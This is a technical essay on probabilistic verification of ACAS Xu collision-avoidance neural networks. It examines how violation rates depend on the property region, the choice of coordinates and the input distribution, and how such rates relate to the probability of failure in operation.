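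Suppose the inputs vary independently and the real density along each axis is at most twice the uniform one. With five axes, the ratio of real to uniform density can reach 2⁵ = 32, which is too large to call moderate. The violation rate of 1.43 percent for N₄,₃ could then mean a failure probability of up to 46 percent, and the 0.15 percent for N₄,₉ up to 4.8 percent. These are worst cases, in which all the violations lie where all five densities peak.

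A factor of two per axis may also be too optimistic. For the bearing in φ2, a rough model has nearly stationary intruders spread evenly over the map and a fast ownship flying straight. Intruders then come within range mostly from ahead and never from behind, with a density proportional to the cosine of the bearing. Dead ahead, that density is π (about 3.1) times the uniform one. If one counts every second of flight instead of every new encounter, the bearings are uniformly distributed. The mismatch therefore depends on what counts as a single use of the network.

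Corsi and colleagues go further than the premise and call the violation rate an upper bound on the actual probability of failure. They support this with two plots for cart-pole, one of the states the controller visited in 10,000 episodes and one of the violating inputs. The two sets barely overlap. The rate does overstate the danger for that controller and that property, but the plots give no reason to expect this in general. A good cart-pole controller keeps the cart near the centre and the pole near upright. If each of the four inputs stays within the middle tenth of its range, all real inputs lie in 0.01 percent of the volume and the density ratio reaches 10,000 or more. A violation rate of 0.01 percent could then mean that the controller fails all the time. Cart-pole has only four inputs, so having few inputs is not enough to make the premise hold.

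### What each extra input does

The table shows how quickly the problem worsens as inputs are added. The third column gives the share of a box in which at least one input is in the lowest or highest 5 percent of its range. This share is 1 − 0.9ⁿ for n inputs, because each input has a 90 percent chance of avoiding both ends. The next column repeats the calculation with the density doubled on every independent axis, and the last column gives the number of points in a grid with 100 values per input.

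| Inputs | Example | Volume within 5% of a face | Largest density ratio | Grid points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ACAS Xu | 41% | 32 | 10¹⁰ |
| 9 | robot arm | 61% | 512 | 10¹⁸ |
| 12 | wheeled robot with lidar | 72% | 4,096 | 10²⁴ |
| 784 | image of 28 × 28 pixels | almost 100% | about 10²³⁶ | 10¹⁵⁶⁸ |

For ACAS Xu, 41 percent is too high. The two angles wrap around, so −π and π are the same direction and those axes have no ends. Only the distance and the two speeds have ends, which gives 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. The region of φ2, however, lies entirely in a corner of the range, where the distance and both speeds are extreme.

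The near-face share matters because extreme values of several inputs rarely occur together in practice, while a uniform draw picks each input independently. The middle of the box also holds a smaller share of the volume as inputs are added. The largest ball that fits inside a cube takes up 16 percent of its volume in five dimensions and 0.03 percent in twelve. *The tentacles landscape* (2026) likewise notes that high-dimensional cubes have most of their volume in narrow corners far from the centre.

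Shapes also become harder to inspect as the number of inputs grows. A basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which a system settles into one behaviour. In *Basins with tentacles* (2021), Zhang and Strogatz found that the basins of large networks of coupled oscillators resemble an octopus, with long arms that run through the whole state space, so no smaller box encloses them. *The tentacles landscape* describes a case where standard optimization software assigned starting points to the wrong basins and produced a false, fractal-looking picture. The violating sets of neural networks may or may not have this shape, but if they do, a short list of boxes would describe them badly.

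Sampling can still estimate the violation rate, but there is no longer a map of where the violations are, or any reason to think that the uniform distribution resembles the inputs the network receives in use.

### Few inputs are neither enough nor strictly necessary

Suppose a network's two inputs are the readings of two altimeters on one aircraft, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the readings never differ by more than 0.01, all real inputs fall in a strip that covers about 2 percent of the input square. A network that fails everywhere on the strip and nowhere else has a violation rate of about 2 percent but always fails in use, while one that fails everywhere except on the strip has a rate of about 98 percent and never fails in use. Even with only two inputs, the violation rate doesn't show how often the network fails in use here, because the inputs depend on each other.

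Volume can also be meaningful when there are many inputs. If a hundred independent inputs each have a density within 1 percent of uniform, the ratio cannot exceed 1.01¹⁰⁰, about 2.7, which is far below 32. It also helps if only a few inputs vary at a time. In their experiments on power grids with 100 nodes, Büttner and colleagues disturb a single node while the others start at or near normal operation, so the random draw involves only a handful of quantities. For correlated inputs, Jia and Rinard suggest rounding them jointly, so that the grid leaves out combinations that never occur. A large number of inputs is best treated as a warning sign, since whether volume is meaningful depends more on whether the inputs are independent and have a density close to uniform.

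### Older uses of volume

Control engineers were measuring volumes of this kind in the 1980s. In *Stochastic Robustness of Linear Control Systems*, a 1989 conference paper, Stengel and Ryan asked how likely a control system is to become unstable when its parts differ from their nominal values. They drew the values at random, checked the stability of each resulting system and reported the unstable share. They used the uniform distribution to represent tolerances, because quality control throws out parts beyond the limits and any value inside the limits may turn up. One of their examples has a single uncertain parameter. The probability of instability was 0.48 when they drew the parameter from a Gaussian whose standard deviation was half the width of the interval from 0.875 to 1.0625, and 0.27 when they drew it uniformly from that interval. The uniform result is a violation rate in one dimension,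 since the system is unstable when the parameter is below 0.9243, which is the case in 26 percent of the interval. With a second controller and a narrower interval, switching from the Gaussian to the uniform distribution lowered the probability from 0.33 to 0.01, nearly all of it because such a Gaussian puts about a third of its draws outside the interval. Ray and Stengel, in *A Monte Carlo Approach to the Analysis of Control System Robustness*, later applied the technique to performance as well as stability.

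Basin stability, a measure from physics, is a closer parallel. In *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013) take a system with more than one stable state, such as a rainforest that could tip into savanna, and measure what share of a chosen box of starting states leads back to the desirable stable state. They use a uniform distribution because nobody knows the strength or direction of the next disturbance. They acknowledge that the measure contains no information about actual disturbances and recommend combining it with non-uniform measures. In *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016) define basin stability as the probability of return under a distribution that "encodes our knowledge" of likely disturbances, and give the uniform distribution as an example. *Computing Resilience Measures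 in Dynamical Systems* (2025) defines it the same way.

Schultz and colleagues also found that geometry can make volume estimates unreliable. In some systems, every point that leads to one outcome has points arbitrarily close to it that lead to another, and the estimates then changed by up to 50 percent depending on the computer's numerical precision. ReLU networks don't have this problem, because the inputs that violate a property such as φ2 form finitely many flat-sided pieces.

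Menck and colleagues worked with far more than a few variables. Their main example has 100 coupled oscillators with three variables each, so 300 dimensions, and they used 500 random starting states per estimate. They repeated the analysis with a second box, about 10⁹⁴ times smaller in volume, and saw no qualitative difference in the outcomes. They concluded that regular networks return to the synchronized state more reliably than random ones. A ranking like this can stay the same even when the box changes so much that nobody would expect any single percentage to.

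## How the rate changes with the region and the coordinates

Changing the input box usually changes networks' violation rates, though their ranking can stay the same. The network N₄,₃ violates φ2 on 1.43 percent of the property region, according to ProVe_SLR's exact count. The same violating inputs make up about 0.0003 percent of the network's whole input range. Both figures are correct, but either one alone could easily mislead a reader.

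### The choice of property region

The region of φ2 fills 0.0198 percent of the input range, and 1.43 percent of that region is 0.00028 percent of the range, or about three inputs in a million.

Widening a region dilutes the rate if the added part contains proportionally fewer violations than the original. Suppose the original region has volume V₁ and rate r₁, and the added part has volume V₂ and rate r₂. The rate over both together is the weighted average

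r = (r₁V₁ + r₂V₂) / (V₁ + V₂).

The limits of φ2 seem to have been chosen for convenience. With the scaling constants in *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a MathWorks tutorial for MATLAB, the distance limit of 55,947.691 feet is exactly 0.6 in scaled units, and the two speed limits are 0.45 and −0.45. A distance limit of 0.5, which is just as round, corresponds to 49,922 feet and would make the region 2.25 times as large. If N₄,₃ had no violations in the added part, its rate would fall from 1.43 to 0.63 percent without any change to the network.

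Narrowing a region can have the opposite effect, and the lookup table gives a hint of how strong it could be for φ2. Julian and colleagues describe an extra penalty on the score of clear of conflict (COC), meant to stop the system from ending an alert too early. It applies when the previous advisory was a turn and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if both flew straight on. In their plot of the COC scores, the penalty forms a band that extends to long distances. The score is about 0 outside the band and −15 or lower inside it, where higher scores are better.

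In the region of φ2 the intruder hardly moves, so the two aircraft pass within 4,000 feet of each other only if the intruder is almost dead ahead. That band of bearings is about 8 degrees wide, a little over 2 percent of all bearings. Sampled violation rates for φ2 run from 0.15 to 2.8 percent, so the band is roughly the right size to account for most of the violations. It would also explain why COC can rank below all four turns. This is a conjecture, because Julian and colleagues later removed the penalty from the training data, and the released networks may date from before or after that change.

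If the conjecture is right, all violations of N₄,₃ lie within 9 degrees of dead ahead, and a property restricted to those bearings would have a violation rate of 29 percent. The table compares this rate with the rates for wider regions, counting the same violating inputs in every row.

| Region used as the denominator | Share of the input range | Share of the region taken up by N₄,₃'s violations of φ2 |
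|---|---|---|
| φ2's region, intruder within 9 degrees of dead ahead | 0.00099% | 29%, if all the violations lie there |
| φ2's region | 0.0198% | 1.43% |
| φ2's region with all distances allowed | 0.25% | 0.11% |
| whole input range | 100% | 0.00028% |

φ2 requires that COC never be the worst advisory, but COC ought to be the worst when an intruder is 1,500 feet ahead and closing. Extending φ2 to such inputs would count good advice as violations, so the last two rows are not violation rates for an extended φ2.

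The 1.43 percent figure is right for judging how well N₄,₃ meets the requirement and for comparing it with another network on the same property. The whole-range figure suits questions about the network as a whole, such as how much of the input range a fallback must cover to override the network on its known failures.

As a measure of danger the whole-range figure is poor, because it reduces every narrowly drawn property to almost nothing. Property φ3 forbids COC as the best advisory when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and flying towards the ownship. Its region fills 0.0000025 percent of the input range. A network that failed on every input in that region would have a whole-range figure over a hundred times smaller than the one N₄,₃ gets for ranking COC last against distant, slow intruders. (Katz and colleagues proved φ3 for all 42 networks they tested, so this network is hypothetical.)

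Some regions have no five-dimensional volume. In φ4 the intruder's relative heading is exactly 0, so the region is a four-dimensional slice of the input range. Its violation rate can be defined only over the other four inputs. The violations make up a zero share of the whole input range even if the network fails everywhere in the region.

The region of φ6 includes distances up to 62,000 feet, past the end of the input range at 60,760, so the denominator of its violation rate depends on whether a tool cuts off the excess. The networks' developers scaled each input by the width of its range in the training data, which is 60,261 feet for distance. This suggests that the data began at 499 feet. The region of φ5 runs from 250 to 400 feet, so a violation rate for φ5 would describe the network only where it probably had no training data.

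### Distance and area

Converting feet to metres, or to the networks' scaled units, does not change a violation rate. The conversion shifts each input and divides it by a constant, so the volumes of the violating set and the property region shrink by the same factor, about 3 × 10¹² for the ACAS Xu scaling, and their ratio stays the same.

A nonlinear change of coordinates stretches some parts of the region more than others, so nothing cancels. The ring between 1,500 and 1,800 feet from the ownship takes up 300 of the 60,760 feet on the distance axis, or 0.49 percent. On a map, its share of the disk around the aircraft is

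(1,800² − 1,500²) / 60,760² = 0.027 percent,

which is 18 times smaller. The ring that φ2 covers, at the outer edge, grows instead, from 7.9 percent of the axis to 15.2 percent of the disk.

Joseph Bertrand published a famous version of this problem in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/2 if one draws the chord's distance from the centre uniformly, and 1/4 if one draws its midpoint uniformly from the disk. The first method is uniform in distance and the second in area, which is the same difference as here.

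Each choice implies a different distribution of intruders. A uniform distribution over distance fits an intruder that flies straight at the ownship at constant speed, since it covers equal distances in equal times. A uniform distribution over area fits intruders scattered evenly over a map. Determining which is closer to real encounters requires information about air traffic that the network does not contain.

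The choice between measuring by distance and by area matters little when the property region is narrow. Within φ2's region, the area per foot of distance grows by only 9 percent from the inner edge to the outer one. The violation rate of N₄,₃ by area would therefore be between 1.37 and 1.49 percent, wherever in the region the violations are. The choice matters much more for a property like φ7, whose region is the whole input range. A network that violated φ7 on exactly the inputs with the intruder within 5,000 feet would have a violation rate of 8.2 percent by distance and 0.7 percent by area.

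*Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, by Irfan, Julian and colleagues, studies a prototype of ACAS sXu, the variant for small drones. Its lookup table gives the intruder's position as a distance, from 499 to 36,656 feet, and a bearing, while its networks take x and y, each from −36,656 to 36,656 feet. The table therefore covers a disk, and the networks' input box is a square around it. If inputs are drawn uniformly from the square, 21 percent of them fall in its corners, beyond the table's greatest distance.

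Irfan and colleagues also report a volume share, which they call the robust volume ratio. They group neighbouring table points with the same advisory into boxes and use the verifier Marabou to search each box for inputs on which the network's advisory differs. They split a box that contains such an input until each piece either contains none or is very small. The ratio is the volume of the pieces that contain none divided by the volume of the box. Each box ends at its outermost table points, so the strips between groups with different advisories belong to no box. Irfan and colleagues left these strips out because the advisory has to change somewhere in each one. That is reasonable, but the network is most likely to differ from the table there, so the ratio describes only the easier part of the input range.

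### Counting the points of a lookup table

A violation rate found by counting the points in a lookup table still depends on the choice of coordinates, because counting gives each state the same weight only if the points are evenly spaced. The current ACAS Xu tables that Boniol and colleagues examined have 10 values of τ, 41 distances, 39 bearings, 39 headings and 12 speeds for each aircraft, or about 90 million states for each of the five previous advisories. The distances are almost certainly not evenly spaced.

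Julian and colleagues say that the developers made an earlier version of the table small enough to use by removing states where the scores vary smoothly. The remaining points are densest where the scores change quickly. The scaling constants that MathWorks lists are consistent with this. The developers shifted each input so that its average over the training data was zero. For distance, the shift is 19,791 feet, well below the middle of the range at 30,380 feet, so the table points must be denser at short range. For the two speeds, the shift is exactly the middle of the range, as it would be with even spacing.

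Suppose that 18 of the 41 distances lie below 10,000 feet, an invented layout that is compatible with that average. A network that fails on exactly the states where the intruder is closer than 10,000 feet then has a violation rate of 44 percent by table points, 16 percent by distance and 2.7 percent by area.

The effect appears in the published numbers for the small test grid of Jia and Rinard. The 60 points in the region of property φ9 are 0.0070 percent of the grid, but the region is only about 0.00013 percent of the volume of the box that the grid spans, some 50 times less. Most of the difference comes from the intruder's heading. φ9 allows a heading interval of 0.01 radians, which is 0.16 percent of the circle, but the interval contains one of the grid's 41 headings, or 2.4 percent of them. The grid also counts one direction twice, because its headings run from −π to π, which are the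 same direction.

A table can also be too coarse to test a property well. If the 12 ownship speeds are 100 feet per second apart and the intruder speeds are evenly spaced, the region of φ2 contains only one ownship speed, 1,200 feet per second, and one intruder speed, 0. A count over the table would then test φ2 only for motionless intruders, for which the 39 headings all describe the same physical situation. Jia and Rinard note that the speed values of the original table are not public, so outsiders cannot check the spacing.

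The system looks up the nearest table point, so each point represents a cell of states. Weighting each point by the volume of its cell corrects the count by turning it back into a share of volume, but one still has to choose the coordinates in which to measure volume.

### Averages over calm and critical states

Even with a fixed region and grid, a single percentage may not show the violation rate in the part of the region that matters most. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the ACAS Xu networks with the tables, taking the first network for each previous advisory. They measured how often network and table gave the same advisory, separately for states where the table's advisory is COC and states where it is a turn. Each agreement rate is 100 percent minus the violation rate of the property "the network's advisory matches the table's" on that set of states.

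The last column is calculated by assuming, for illustration, that COC is the table's advisory in 95 percent of the states. The last row is for a hypothetical network that always advises COC.

| Network | Previous advisory | Agreement where the table has COC | Agreement where the table has a turn | Overall, if 95% of states are COC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁,₁ | clear of conflict | 97.76% | 57.44% | 95.7% |
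| N₂,₁ | weak left | 96.58% | 69.95% | 95.2% |
| N₃,₁ | weak right | 92.30% | 68.53% | 91.1% |
| N₄,₁ | strong left | 98.54% | 59.58% | 96.6% |
| N₅,₁ | strong right | 98.22% | 59.87% | 96.3% |
| always COC | any | 100% | 0% | 95.0% |

Under this assumption, a network that never turns would score about as well overall as the real networks, and better than N₃,₁. A network could therefore reach 95 percent agreement while missing every manoeuvre.

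The figures for turns do not show how serious the disagreements are, because a network that advises weak right where the table has strong right counts as wrong, just like one that advises no turn at all. On the COC states every disagreement is a needless turn. The networks for weak left and weak right, N₂,₁ and N₃,₁, make one on 3.4 percent and 7.7 percent of these states. Julian, Lopez and colleagues found in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that an earlier table was nearly symmetric between left and right, so the difference probably arose in training.

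Earlier comparisons gave better results for turns. The single large network that came before the 45 small ones differed from its table on 2.02 percent of all points and reproduced 90 to 94 percent of the turning advisories. The networks in the 2026 comparison are much smaller. Their developers may also have trained them on an older table, since the table in the earlier papers had 120 million states and the current tables have about 450 million. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences between the two versions.

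Published accuracy figures for such networks are usually single averages over table points. Jia and Rinard report 96.87 and 98.54 percent for their two networks and consider this sufficient for practical use. They do state the weighting, which is uniform over the table entries. An average by area would probably give even less weight to the turns, since they are mostly needed at short range.

### What a report has to state

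Someone who wants to reproduce a violation rate, or compare it with another, needs the following details.

1. **The network.** MathWorks explains that two versions of the ACAS Xu networks are in circulation, one that takes feet and radians and one that takes scaled inputs. Its description of the file names puts τ before the previous advisory, but its own example has them the other way round, and a reader who followed the description would take N₄,₃ for N₃,₄. It is safer to give both values in words.
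2. **The property region.** This means an interval with units for every input, including any input held fixed, and whether the tool cut the region off at the edge of the input range.
3. **The output condition, and whether the lowest or the highest score wins.** MathWorks multiplies the scores by −1 when it imports the networks, so that φ2 has to forbid the lowest score for COC where the original forbids the highest. Boniol and colleagues report that φ2 fails on three of the five tables, but the compressed form in which they checked it stores only the winning advisory. Whether COC ranks last cannot be read from that, so they probably tested a different condition.
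4. **The weighting.** A volume share needs its coordinates, for example "uniform in distance and bearing". A count needs the grid, with the actual values along each axis if they are unevenly spaced.
5. **The treatment of undecided or discarded pieces.** The tests in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* drop regions smaller than 10⁻⁵. As a share of the property region that is negligible. As a volume in scaled units it would be 5 percent of φ2's region, more than the entire violating set of any network in the family.

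For N₄,₃, a sufficient statement would be something like: "The released network for previous advisory strong left and τ = 5 seconds gives COC the highest of the five scores on 1.43 percent of the region with distance 55,947.691 to 60,760 feet, ownship speed 1,145 to 1,200 feet per second, intruder speed 0 to 60 feet per second, and any bearing and heading. The network chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The percentage is a share of volume, with the five quantities distributed uniformly, and comes from an exact count. The region is 0.0198 percent of the input range."

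## Volume and the probability of failure in operation

To convert a violation rate, such as the 1.43 percent for N₄,₃, into a probability of failure in flight, one must know how often each input in the property region occurs. The same problem arises with ordinary software. If ten of a program's thousand functions fail, how often users see a failure depends on how often they use those ten. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories described a remedy in *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993). Developers list the things users do with a program, assign each a probability of occurring, and test in those proportions. The failure rate in testing then predicts the failure rate in use.

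For a neural network, the operational distribution takes the place of Musa's list. The operational failure probability is the probability that the network violates the property on an input drawn from this distribution. Zhao, Huang and colleagues applied the idea to classifiers in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (2021). They divide the input space into small cells, estimate the share of each cell on which the network errs, multiply it by the probability that an input in use falls into that cell, and add up the products. The share for one cell is effectively a violation rate. It approximates the probability of an error on inputs in that cell because the cell is small enough for real inputs to spread roughly evenly over it. This justification does not extend to the region of φ2, which leaves bearing and heading free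 and is therefore very large.

### From a share of volume to a probability

Let R be the property region, V the violating set and r the violation rate. Let p(x) be the density of the real inputs that fall inside R, scaled so that it integrates to 1 over R. The uniform density is 1/|R|, so the density ratio is w(x) = p(x) · |R|. The probability that a real input from the region breaks the property is

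P(V | R) = ∫_V p(x) dx = (1/|R|) ∫_V w(x) dx = r · w̄,

where w̄ is the average density ratio on the violating set. An average lies between the smallest and the largest value, so the probability lies between r times the smallest density ratio on V and r times the largest. The ratio on the safe part of the region drops out.

The operational failure probability over everything the network does also depends on P(R), the chance that an input in use falls into the region at all:

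P(V) = P(R) · r · w̄.

The table shows the calculation for a rate of 1.43 percent, assuming for illustration that one decision in 100,000 falls into the region and that the system decides once per second.

| Average density ratio on the violating set | What it would mean | Failure probability within the region | Average time between violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the aircraft never meets a violating input | 0% | none occur |
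| 1 | violating inputs are as common as the rest of the region | 1.43% | 1,940 hours |
| 20 | see below | 28.6% | 97 hours |
| 70 | the aircraft meets only violating inputs | 100% | 28 hours |

A ratio of 20 is plausible. If every distant, slow intruder appeared within 9 degrees of dead ahead, the real density in that band would be 360/18 = 20 times the uniform density. If the conjecture about the extra penalty in the lookup table is right, all the violations of N₄,₃ lie in that band. The average ratio cannot exceed 1/r, about 70, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

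A violation rate strictly between 0 and 100 percent is therefore compatible with any failure probability from 0 to 100 percent. Only a proof that no input in R violates the property needs no assumption about traffic, because the probability of a violation there is then zero under any distribution.

### The claim that the rate is an upper bound

Corsi and colleagues call the violation rate an upper bound on the probability of failure, and they describe the output of their tool ProVe as an overestimate of the probability that a property fails in a real execution. A tool that counts undecided boxes as violations overestimates the volume of the violating set, and smaller boxes reduce this error. Whether the rate also overestimates the probability of failure depends on the traffic, which cannot be learned from the network alone.

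Overestimating the volume does little to prevent underestimating the probability of failure. After ten seconds of branch and bound, the sound upper limit for N₄,₃ was 2.92 percent, twice the true rate. With an average density ratio of 20, the failure probability would still be almost ten times that limit. It is also unclear whether ProVe overestimates the volume, because the paper's formal definition counts only the boxes on which the network certainly breaks the property, and their total volume cannot exceed the true volume.

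By the formula above, the claim is true exactly when w̄ is at most 1, meaning that real inputs are no denser on the violating set than on the region as a whole. The cart-pole plots of Corsi and colleagues barely overlap, which suggests that w̄ is close to 0 for that controller. There is reason to expect the same of other networks trained by reinforcement learning, because they train mostly on the states they visit often, so their mistakes should be concentrated in states they rarely reach.

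Corsi and colleagues warn, based on the same plots, that ordinary testing would probably miss these errors, which may then appear in deployment. The warning makes sense only if the inputs in deployment differ from those in the simulator, in which case the plots no longer support the upper bound either. A count of the episodes that entered the violating set would have been more useful than a picture. If none of 10,000 independent episodes entered it, the chance of entering it in an episode would be below 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence, whatever the violation rate.

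For cart-pole, the violation rate can also understate how often violations occur in operation. A controller that can only push left or right balances the pole by switching between the two, so it spends most of its time near the states where its choice flips. Suppose a property requires a push to the right whenever the pole leans right by up to 12 degrees, and the network gets this wrong for leans below half a degree. The violation rate is about 4 percent. But a good controller keeps the pole within half a degree of upright most of the time, so most of the inputs from that region in operation would be violations, though probably harmless ones.

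The model of nearly stationary intruders gives the same result for φ2. Under this model, new intruders are about 3.1 times as dense straight ahead as under the uniform distribution. If the violations of N₄,₃ lie within 9 degrees of straight ahead, the failure probability within the region is about 4.5 percent, three times the violation rate.

Corsi and colleagues also compared violation rates with a measure of collisions. They trained six collision avoidance networks to the same reward and computed their violation rates for two properties, which forbid turning left when an intruder is close on the left and turning right when one is close on the right. They checked the networks' choices against the correct advisories in a public set of safety-critical situations and reported the mismatches as a collision percentage.

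| Violation rate | Collision percentage |
|---|---|
| about 50% | 14.21% |
| about 40% | 9.34% |
| about 30% | 8.22% |
| about 20% | 5.04% |
| about 10% | 3.71% |
| about 5% | 0.72% |

The violation rate is higher than the collision percentage in every row, by a factor of 2.7 to 7, and the two fall together. This is decent evidence that the rate can rank networks trained in the same way, but weak evidence that it is an upper bound, because the two columns have different denominators and count different mistakes, and a fixed list of dangerous situations is not a sample of flights. A seventh network satisfied all 15 standard ACAS properties, so its violation rate for them was zero, but its collision percentage was 0.56.

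### When the uniform distribution is the worst case

There is a theorem under which the claim of Corsi and colleagues would be correct. Control engineers had long tested designs by drawing uncertain parameters from a distribution that they picked more or less arbitrarily. Barmish and Lagoa (1997), in *The uniform distribution*, asked instead which distribution in a whole class gives the lowest probability that a system performs well. Their answer is the uniform distribution, under these conditions:

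1. The parameters are independent of each other.
2. Each parameter lies in an interval centred on its nominal value. Its density is symmetric about that value and never rises with distance from it.
3. The set of parameter values for which the system performs well is convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it) and symmetric about the nominal point.

The proof uses the fact that a symmetric density that never rises away from the centre is a mixture of uniform distributions over smaller centred intervals, like a stack of blocks with the widest at the bottom. If the parameters are independent, their joint distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions over smaller centred boxes. The share of a centred box that lies in a convex, symmetric good set can only fall as the box widens. The uniform distribution over the full box therefore gives the good set its lowest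 probability.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the third condition matters. Inputs range from −1 to 1, with a triangular density that peaks at 0. If the system fails only beyond ±0.9, the violation rate is 10 percent and the failure probability is 1 percent. If it fails only within ±0.1, the violation rate is still 10 percent, but the failure probability is 19 percent.

The second condition comes from manufacturing. Lagoa and Barmish motivate their class of distributions this way in their tutorial on the approach, *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, and the condition suits a resistor made to a nominal 100 ohms. *Worst-case properties of the uniform distribution and randomized algorithms for robustness analysis* (1998), a follow-up from another group, also starts from the observation that an estimated probability means little without a reasonable distribution, and evaluates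 the uniform distribution by two worst-case criteria.

ACAS Xu does not meet the conditions. Its inputs depend on each other, since the speeds and headings of two aircraft affect the bearing at which they come into range. The speeds also have no nominal value in the middle of φ2's intervals. Ownship speeds presumably become rarer from 1,145 to 1,200 feet per second, and intruder speeds more common from 0 to 60. The bearing comes closest to meeting the conditions, because new intruders cluster symmetrically around dead ahead.

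The third condition probably fails, and in a way that could reverse the theorem's conclusion. For the safe part of φ2's region to be convex and symmetric, the violations would have to lie at the outer edges in matching pairs. If they lie around dead ahead, they run through the centre of the region. If the violating set were convex and symmetric, the uniform distribution would make a violation as unlikely as possible, and the violation rate would be a lower bound.

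The mixture argument still gives an upper bound on the failure probability when the shape of the safe set is unknown, as long as the first two conditions hold. The bound is the highest violation rate on any smaller box with the same centre, which an engineer can compute by shrinking the box along one axis at a time and along several together. For N₄,₃, restricting only the bearing, to 9 degrees on either side, would raise the violation rate from 1.43 to 29 percent if the conjecture holds.

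### Noise around one measured state

Papers on probabilistic verification use "input distribution" to mean three things. The uniform distribution over a region only measures size and does not describe any process that produces inputs. A noise distribution describes what the sensors might report when the true state is fixed. The operational distribution describes the states that aircraft encounter in flight, together with the sensor noise.

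In *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks*, Converse, Filieri and colleagues (2020) studied noise. Their tool, SpaceScanner, runs the network on a concrete input and records which neurons are on. All the inputs with the same pattern form a convex, flat-sided piece of the input space on which the network is linear, so the tool can work out the advisory everywhere on that piece and compute the piece's probability. It repeats this with inputs whose patterns it has not yet seen. The probabilities of the explored pieces give sound limits, which tighten as the tool explores more.

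The hard step is computing the probability that an input falls in a given piece. *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (2020) tests methods for this on six randomly chosen activation patterns of an ACAS Xu network.

Boetius and colleagues repeated the ACAS Xu part of the study on the network N₁,₁. They used 25 reference inputs, five for each advisory. They let the distance and the bearing vary by at most 5 percent of their ranges, about 3,000 feet and 18 degrees, and kept the other three inputs fixed. For each reference input they bounded the probability of each of the five advisories, for a total of 125 problems. Their algorithm took 21 seconds on average and 209 at most, compared with SpaceScanner's average of 33 minutes on better hardware.

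The probability here is that the network gives a particular advisory, an event unrelated to φ2. It measures how much the advice at one state depends on exact sensor readings, which is useful for judging the sensors. Estimating an operational failure probability from such figures would require averaging them over the states that aircraft meet. The 25 reference inputs are a poor substitute for those states. Boetius and colleagues drew them at random because the training data is not public, and the network advises a turn at 20 of them, whereas it should advise none for most of a flight. Even if the 25 inputs were a fair sample and the network were reliable at all of them, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the share of states where it is unreliable would still be 11 percent.

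### Methods for inputs that are not uniform

In principle, computing a failure probability for a given distribution is no harder than computing a volume. If running the network on inputs drawn from the distribution takes little compute, plain sampling works as it does for the uniform distribution. With a million samples and a failure probability near 3 percent, the standard error is about 0.02 percentage points. The methods below compute guaranteed bounds instead of statistical estimates.

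**Boxes with any distribution.** The branch-and-bound algorithm of Boetius and colleagues needs only the probability of each box from the input distribution. In every round it examines the most probable undecided boxes and updates its limits with the probabilities of those it can settle. It therefore accepts any distribution for which a formula gives the probability of a box, including independent inputs with known cumulative distributions, mixtures of these, and Bayesian networks, which describe dependent variables through a chain of conditional probabilities. A histogram of recorded encounters would also qualify, because it is a mixture of uniform distributions over its cells.

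A Gaussian with correlated inputs has no such formula, so Boetius and colleagues add a linear layer before the network to turn independent Gaussian inputs into correlated ones. The algorithm then works on the independent inputs. If the region is a flat-sided shape other than a box, they enclose it in a box and divide the probability of a violation inside the shape by the probability of the shape. For φ2, however, they used only the uniform distribution over the region, with the event that Katz and colleagues defined. Their results for N₄,₃ after an hour, 1.12 to 1.75 percent, therefore bound a violation rate.

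*ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines a ProbStar as a set of points c + Gα, where c is a centre, G is a matrix and α is a vector of Gaussian variables that must satisfy linear constraints Cα ≤ d. The probability of a ProbStar is the probability that α satisfies these constraints. For example, an intruder speed of 30 + 10α feet per second, with α between −3 and 3, covers φ2's interval from 0 to 60 and makes speeds near 30 the most likely.

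Each linear layer of the network changes only c and G. Each ReLU neuron whose sum can be positive or negative splits the ProbStar in two and adds a constraint to each part. If a neuron switches on at 45 feet per second, the "on" part has the extra constraint α ≥ 1.5 and about 6.6 percent of the probability. At the last layer, the tool adds up the probabilities of the parts that break the property. With 300 neurons the number of parts can become very large, so in practice the tool drops parts whose probability is below a threshold and therefore reports an interval.

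*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* also assumes Gaussian inputs but goes back to boxes, which it calls hulls. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. If they are correlated, the method rotates the box to match. The method samples inputs, keeps mostly those whose outputs are close to the border between safe and unsafe, and fits a regression tree to them, so the tree's cuts tend to follow the border. The leaves of the tree are the new boxes. CROWN checks each one, and the method repeats the procedure on the undecided box with the highest probability.

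The paper compares this method with ProbStar on nine ACAS Xu networks for property φ2. It reports limits on the probability of being safe, which the table converts into limits on the probability of a violation. The times are for parallel runs.

| Network | Probabilistic hulls | ProbStar |
|---|---|---|
| N₁,₆ | 0.00–1.53% (47 s) | 0.28–6.63% (316 s) |
| N₂,₂ | 0.84–7.59% (241 s) | 1.96–10.75% (430 s) |
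| N₂,₉ | 0.01–4.60% (249 s) | 0.03–12.04% (747 s) |
| N₃,₁ | 2.79–7.67% (190 s) | 3.05–8.61% (274 s) |
| N₃,₆ | 1.78–8.50% (360 s) | 2.08–12.03% (577 s) |
| N₃,₇ | 0.01–7.64% (386 s) | 0.23–8.84% (465 s) |
| N₄,₁ | 0.00–3.83% (155 s) | 0.10–8.50% (347 s) |
| N₄,₇ | 2.07–8.66% (382 s) | 2.08–12.15% (436 s) |
| N₅,₃ | 0.00–2.66% (81 s) | 0.00–4.60% (145 s) |

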